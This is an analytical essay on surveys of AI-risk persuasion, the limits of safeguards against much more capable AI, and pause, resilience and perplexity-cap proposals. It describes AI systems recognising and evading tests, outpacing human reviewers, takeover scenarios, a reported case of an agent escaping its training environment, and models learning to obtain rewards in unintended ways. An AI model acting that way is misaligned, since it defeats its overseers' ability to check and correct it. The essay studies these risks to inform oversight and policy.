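AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants first estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate.

In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3%. In an earlier poll that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it, which suggests that adding a few objections was enough to reverse the effect.

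One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it did poorly at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Such ratings may not measure what participants thought of the reasoning. Estimates also depended on the answer format, and were much lower when people chose from a set of ranges than when they used a slider or typed a number.

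The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about a rival species or human inferiority, which are closest to the argument from a capability gap, came next. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. A reader suggested that this was because it mentioned experts who gave a 5% chance of extinction, which would have reassured the typical participant, who had started at 11%.

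Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found larger changes. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from academics and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

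| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, but an hour with a persuasive speaker could have that effect whether or not they understood the arguments. The survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have felt they ought to look worried afterwards. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The audience was also unusual because its members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, their median answer was 5%.

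Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to conclude much from. Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about the subject were no more worried than those who had heard a little. If the arguments had a large and lasting effect, the first group should have been more worried. But the audience chose to attend, and newcomers curious enough to come to such an event may be more worried than newcomers in general.

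AI experts who are more familiar with AI safety ideas seem to be more worried about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many people with strong machine-learning skills had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that the least familiar were the least concerned. Reading the arguments may have worried people, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read them. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

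### Understanding the argument and rejecting it

People sometimes reject the conclusion because they haven't grasped how large the gap would be, but they can also picture an enormous gap and still disagree. A proponent who fails to persuade someone may assume the first reason, but a better diagram won't help if the person already understands the gap's size.

The study by Koçak and colleagues, first released in December 2025, gives some idea of what people disagree about. Several language models analysed the Lex Fridman transcripts independently, and another model combined their results. A September 2026 revision covers episodes up to number 493 and contains 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, 209 of them about existential risk. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

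The main point of only six chains, from four speakers, was that a large gap in intelligence would make AI uncontrollable. Another five, also from four speakers, relied on AI minds being too alien for people to understand. The most common pessimistic argument in that part of the debate, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity. That argument also assumes a large gap, so the count of six understates how often the idea came up. Still, the low count suggests that few guests treated the gap as enough by itself. The guests all came from one podcast and about 88% of them are men, so they are not a fair sample of the public.

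Many of the optimists disputed the argument's premises. Ten speakers said they saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and three said what matters is whether people keep control of an AI, not how intelligent it is. One speaker accepted that a superintelligence would be "astronomically different" from humans in capability and concluded that it would have no reason to fight over human concerns. Making the gap look bigger would strengthen this speaker's view. A proponent of the disempowerment argument would instead have to address the superintelligence's goals and whether it would need the same land and energy as people.

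In a project published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring people who were concerned about AI risk and people who were sceptical of it closer together. The 22 participants, half from each group, worked to find out why they disagreed. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that they disagreed because they hadn't understood each other's arguments.

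Over a longer period the two groups were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects, such as extinction or a large fall in population, within the next thousand years. The sceptics could evidently imagine AI doing terrible harm, and much of the disagreement seems to have been about how soon it might happen. The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the gap between their shorter-term forecasts, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about one point.

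Individual critics can also understand the argument and still doubt it. Kraus summarises the reasons for thinking humanity would lose, including strategies nobody can anticipate, faster thinking and easy copying, in a way that Yudkowsky and Soares could probably accept. He then doubts that a machine could develop new weapons quickly or defeat billions of other AI agents. Adler mentions the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who fully agrees that an AI will probably escape from a laboratory at some point and do significant damage. Lee doubts that it could cause extinction, partly because he doubts that being so intelligent makes such a difference. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which sets out arguments of the kind AI Impacts polled, lists a similar objection that there are many forms of power, and greater competence may not win out over all the others in time.

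Alexander's *Book Review* suggests a less flattering explanation for some of the doubt. The argument isn't obviously right, and it would be inconvenient if it were, because it would change everything. So people decide that it must be wrong and look for a reason afterwards. Alexander admits to treating warnings about falling sperm counts this way. He also imagines a sceptic replying that he took up AI risk in his twenties because he needed a cause. Since both believers and doubters can be accused of having such motives, the accusation doesn't show who is right.

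Ignoring alarming but unproven claims can also be sensible. Alexander gives the example of overpopulation fears, which led governments to sterilise millions of people by force to prevent a disaster that never came. But ignoring such claims failed badly in early 2020, when commentators dismissed the danger of COVID while it was still mostly confined to China. Someone who dismisses a story about superintelligence may have understood it and grouped it with the many other predicted disasters they don't have time to investigate.

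Researchers could measure understanding separately from belief. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions about AI, read one of five packets of text, and answered again. Four packets varied the type of AI system and whether the text described it in human terms. The fifth contained articles about severe risks, to check that a single reading session could change people's views. The same design could compare a staircase diagram, the story of Sable, and a plain statement of the argument. After reading, participants could explain the argument in their own words, and its proponents could grade the explanations without knowing who agreed with it. Participants could also estimate how likely a takeover is if one five-step story has a 3% chance. Anyone who answers "3%" has overlooked the other ways a takeover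 could happen, which a better explanation could correct. A participant who asks how many other stories there are, and which steps they share, has understood the point and may still think the danger is small.

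## Which decisions turn on the size of the gap?

Two people can agree about everything a machine does today and still want different precautions because they disagree about how far it will surpass humans. A careful colleague can check the machine's work if it is about as capable as a good engineer, but that colleague's approval would provide very little assurance if the machine could outwit every government at once.

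### How far four safeguards stretch

Nobody has tried any safeguard against a superintelligence, so the limits in this table are rough judgements.

| Safeguard | Largest gap at which it could be expected to hold |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | The system is no better at recognising a test than its examiners are at disguising one |
| Human review of open-ended plans | The system is slightly better than the best human teams |
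| Human review of answers with a simple check | No limit, but only for the question that the check covers |
| Greater resources | The system is well above any human organisation but still needs industries that people run |
| Shutting the system down | Very large, if the system runs only on machines that people can switch off and they act in time |

Testing is the first safeguard to become doubtful as the gap grows, because a system could be good at recognising tests even if it is ordinary at everything else. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous and testers catch 90% of the dangerous ones. A system that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If testers catch only 20%, the chance is about 8%, only slightly below the 10% chance before the test. When a system fails, the result is useful however large the gap is, because a system that shows a dangerous ability has that ability.

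Human review still catches a good deal. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. The agents' speed could overwhelm reviewers before the work became too hard for them to follow. An agent that works nonstop at 50 times human speed does 150 eight-hour days' work every 24 hours. If a reviewer can check a day's work in an hour, each agent needs about 19 reviewers a day, each working an eight-hour shift. They could check a sample instead, which would reveal a recurring fault but might miss an important one that occurs only once.

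How much greater resources protect people depends on how well people use them. Grandmasters who started a rook ahead of Leela still lost most of their games. Whether people can shut a system down depends less on intelligence than on where the system runs. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its training environment, so people can stop a system when they notice a problem, at least with the gap at its current size. Stopping a system gets harder as people come to depend on it, even if the gap stays the same.

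Companies usually combine safeguards, and the gap affects how much the combination is worth. If each of four safeguards fails 20% of the time and they fail independently, all four fail together only 0.16% of the time. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the gap is large enough to defeat all four at once. The total is then

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.0016) = 0.101, or about 10%

Improving any one safeguard barely changes the 10% figure. Someone who accepts it will want to keep the gap from growing, while someone who thinks the figure is near zero will want better safeguards.

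### Stop, build resilience, or go in stages

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop anyone from training more capable AI. They suggest that inspectors monitor any collection of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They expect a superintelligence to defeat every safeguard and leave no second chance, so their policy would be the same whether the gap is ten times too large or a million times too large.

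In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They doubt that machines can far surpass trained people with good tools at tasks such as forecasting. They therefore recommend restricting what AI systems can do without permission, monitoring them, and making society resilient, meaning able to absorb failures and recover. They oppose confining AI to a few trusted companies, because one failure could then affect everyone.

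Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the view for a time when AI is more capable. They accept that advanced AI will transform society but expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They chart opinions on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. People who take only the potential seriously, including many heads of AI companies, expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues want a wide range of defences and call resilience the most neglected.

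The chart usefully separates the size of the gap from its effects. But a bottleneck that slows the use of AI doesn't necessarily slow its misuse. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system because doctors, insurers and regulators all have to agree, whereas a hostile system would act without their approval. Resilience would still help against weaker systems, which will probably come first.

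The third policy, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports, is to keep developing AI in stages, with limits on each. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who have the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing of the most advanced models.

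| Policy | View of the gap | The policy is a mistake if |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | It will be large enough to defeat every safeguard | Safeguards would have held, or the enforcers of the ban keep their power for good |
| Resilience and limits on AI's power | People with good tools and control over access can keep the upper hand | A system can gain power that nobody gave it |
| Staged development | It grows in steps that people can measure and prepare for | It jumps, or the measure misses its growth |

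The size of the gap doesn't by itself settle whether to pause AI development. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international deal. Both take the danger of superintelligence seriously, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China.

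A slowdown can also work without anyone measuring the gap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies use less of their computing capacity to make models more capable, and that auditors verify how they use it. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think that is probably not enough to prevent a takeover, so they want people to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

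### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limiting the gap directly. Companies would agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and loosen the limit as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

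Altman and Brockman treat the gap as dangerous even if the machine has the right goals. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". People can switch off many machines they don't understand, but the warning is a reason not to rely on the machine's goals alone, especially when nobody can verify them.

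The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That fairly describes what OpenAI has committed to so far. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules have to be shared because a company that holds back alone falls behind its rivals, and they say OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". This explains why they want an agreement, but it also means the proposal restrains nobody until one exists.

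### What perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model learns first by pretraining, in which it repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity is a score for how well it then predicts text it hasn't seen. If the text has N tokens and the model gave probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN to the tokens that actually came next, then

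perplexity = exp(−(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N)

Suppose a text has three tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

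Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the test text is OpenAI's internal code. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5, then 2.1.

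Those small differences add up over a long text. With a loss 0.15 lower per token, the newer model gives a 1,000-token text a probability e^150 (about 10^65) times higher than the older model does. This large improvement in prediction doesn't show how much more the model can do.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure eight days before Altman and Brockman's post. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from the simple process of training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. If so, it is natural to track how good the predictor is. Perplexity also stays useful longer than ordinary tests, which the best models outgrow within months. Pachocki links scores below 0.8 to the first transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity,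 and wants companies to agree on limits they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

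First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well. The figures below, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces from Kaplan's article, compare four OpenAI models on loss and an index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
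| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just past GPT-4 in 2023 would have had little effect on OpenAI until 2026.

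Kaplan's second drawback is that companies can change a model's perplexity without changing what it can do. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but a subtler change to the training data would be harder to classify because the company might have a good reason for it.

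The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. One possible reason is that a model trained for rewards can learn to get them in ways its developers didn't intend.

Data on open models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how much a limit would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capability among open models with the same perplexity still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so two years' worth would take nearly four. Ivanov doubts that the result applies so directly to them, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort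 into everything else.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still support the proposal, because an incomplete standard can be improved later and even a temporary slowdown gives more time. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better methods that the limit kept them from using. If someone stole those methods or a company broke the agreement, the delayed progress could happen all at once. A limit that held the gap steady for two years could therefore end with a larger jump than any company would have made without it.

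Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This covers more of what people worry about, but they would have to agree on how to weigh the measures against one another, which isn't necessary with a single number.

### Measuring above the human level

Limiting how far AI may exceed human ability requires a scale that still works above human level, which most tests don't provide. When a model answers every question on an exam correctly, the examiners know it can answer their hardest question, but not how much harder a question it could answer. To find out, they would need to write harder questions, which requires someone who knows the answers.

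Perplexity avoids the problem because the correct answer is always the next token in the text, however good the model is. But Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models, which were far less capable than people at most other things. So comparing a model's perplexity with people's is almost no help in measuring the gap that Altman and Brockman want to limit.

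The lowest possible loss is also unknown. Irreducible error keeps it above zero, but a model at 0.76 might be close to it or far from it. Different companies' scores aren't comparable either. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. This second problem looks fixable, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared set of test data.

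Predicting which abilities a model with a given score will have is harder. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki could link scores below 0.8 to new abilities only after models had reached them. Anyone who sets a limit at 0.70 is therefore guessing which abilities models within that limit will have.

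Altman and Brockman tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. This measures the gap by its effect on a safeguard, which is closer to what matters than any intelligence score. An auditor could plant 100 known faults in a system's work and count how many the reviewers found. If they found 95 with one generation of models and 60 with the next, the gap would have grown in a way that affects safety, regardless of any change in perplexity. The count would overstate the reviewers' ability if the planted faults were easier to spot than real ones, which is likely if people had invented them.

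### Being wrong in either direction

Someone who underestimates the gap will trust safeguards beyond the point where they work, and it is easy to make this mistake gradually. If a company has released 50 models without serious harm, that record is good evidence about the next model only if it resembles the earlier ones. The record also makes it harder for the company's staff to argue for a delay. If the mistake led to disempowerment, nobody could correct it afterwards.

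The harms of overestimating the gap are easier to overlook. People who are sure that no defence can work have no reason to improve laboratory security or train reviewers, although both could stop a system only somewhat more capable than people. An exaggerated gap can also make a race look sensible to strategists who hold the "dominance doctrine", since they expect the machine to obey the state that builds it. Someone who makes the same estimate but doubts that the machine would obey may demand a ban instead.

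In *An Alien Mind*, an essay from September 2026, Pachocki calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but adds that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This argument is weaker if the defensive systems would themselves be too capable for people to check.

A simple calculation shows how the errors can be weighed. Let p be the chance of a takeover if nobody pauses, f the fraction of that chance a pause would remove, L the loss from a takeover, and D the cost of the delay, such as medicines that arrive later. A pause is worth it when

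f × p × L > D

If a takeover would be 100 times as bad as the delay, a pause is justified when it lowers the probability of a takeover by more than 1 percentage point. A pause that removed all the danger would be justified if that probability were just over 1%, while one that removed a tenth of the danger would need a probability above 10%. So people who are fairly confident that humans would keep control can still support a pause if they think it would work.

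But this leaves out the risk from enforcing the pause. An authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might never give up its power, and most people would then lose their say over the future, much as they would if a machine took over. If the chance of that is q, and the loss would be as great as from a takeover, f × p has to exceed 1% + q for the pause to be worthwhile. With q at 3%, a pause that removed half the danger would be worthwhile only if p were above 8%. A race to build superintelligence first carries a similar risk, because the winner might keep control for good.

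The drawbacks of a pause also depend on its design. Courts and several governments could share control of enforcement, and the agreement could expire unless they renewed it, which would lower q. Publishing in advance which results would justify loosening the limits would help correct an overestimate of the gap. For instance, if the parties expected reviewers to miss half of all planted faults at the next stage and the reviewers missed only 5%, the next step could come sooner.
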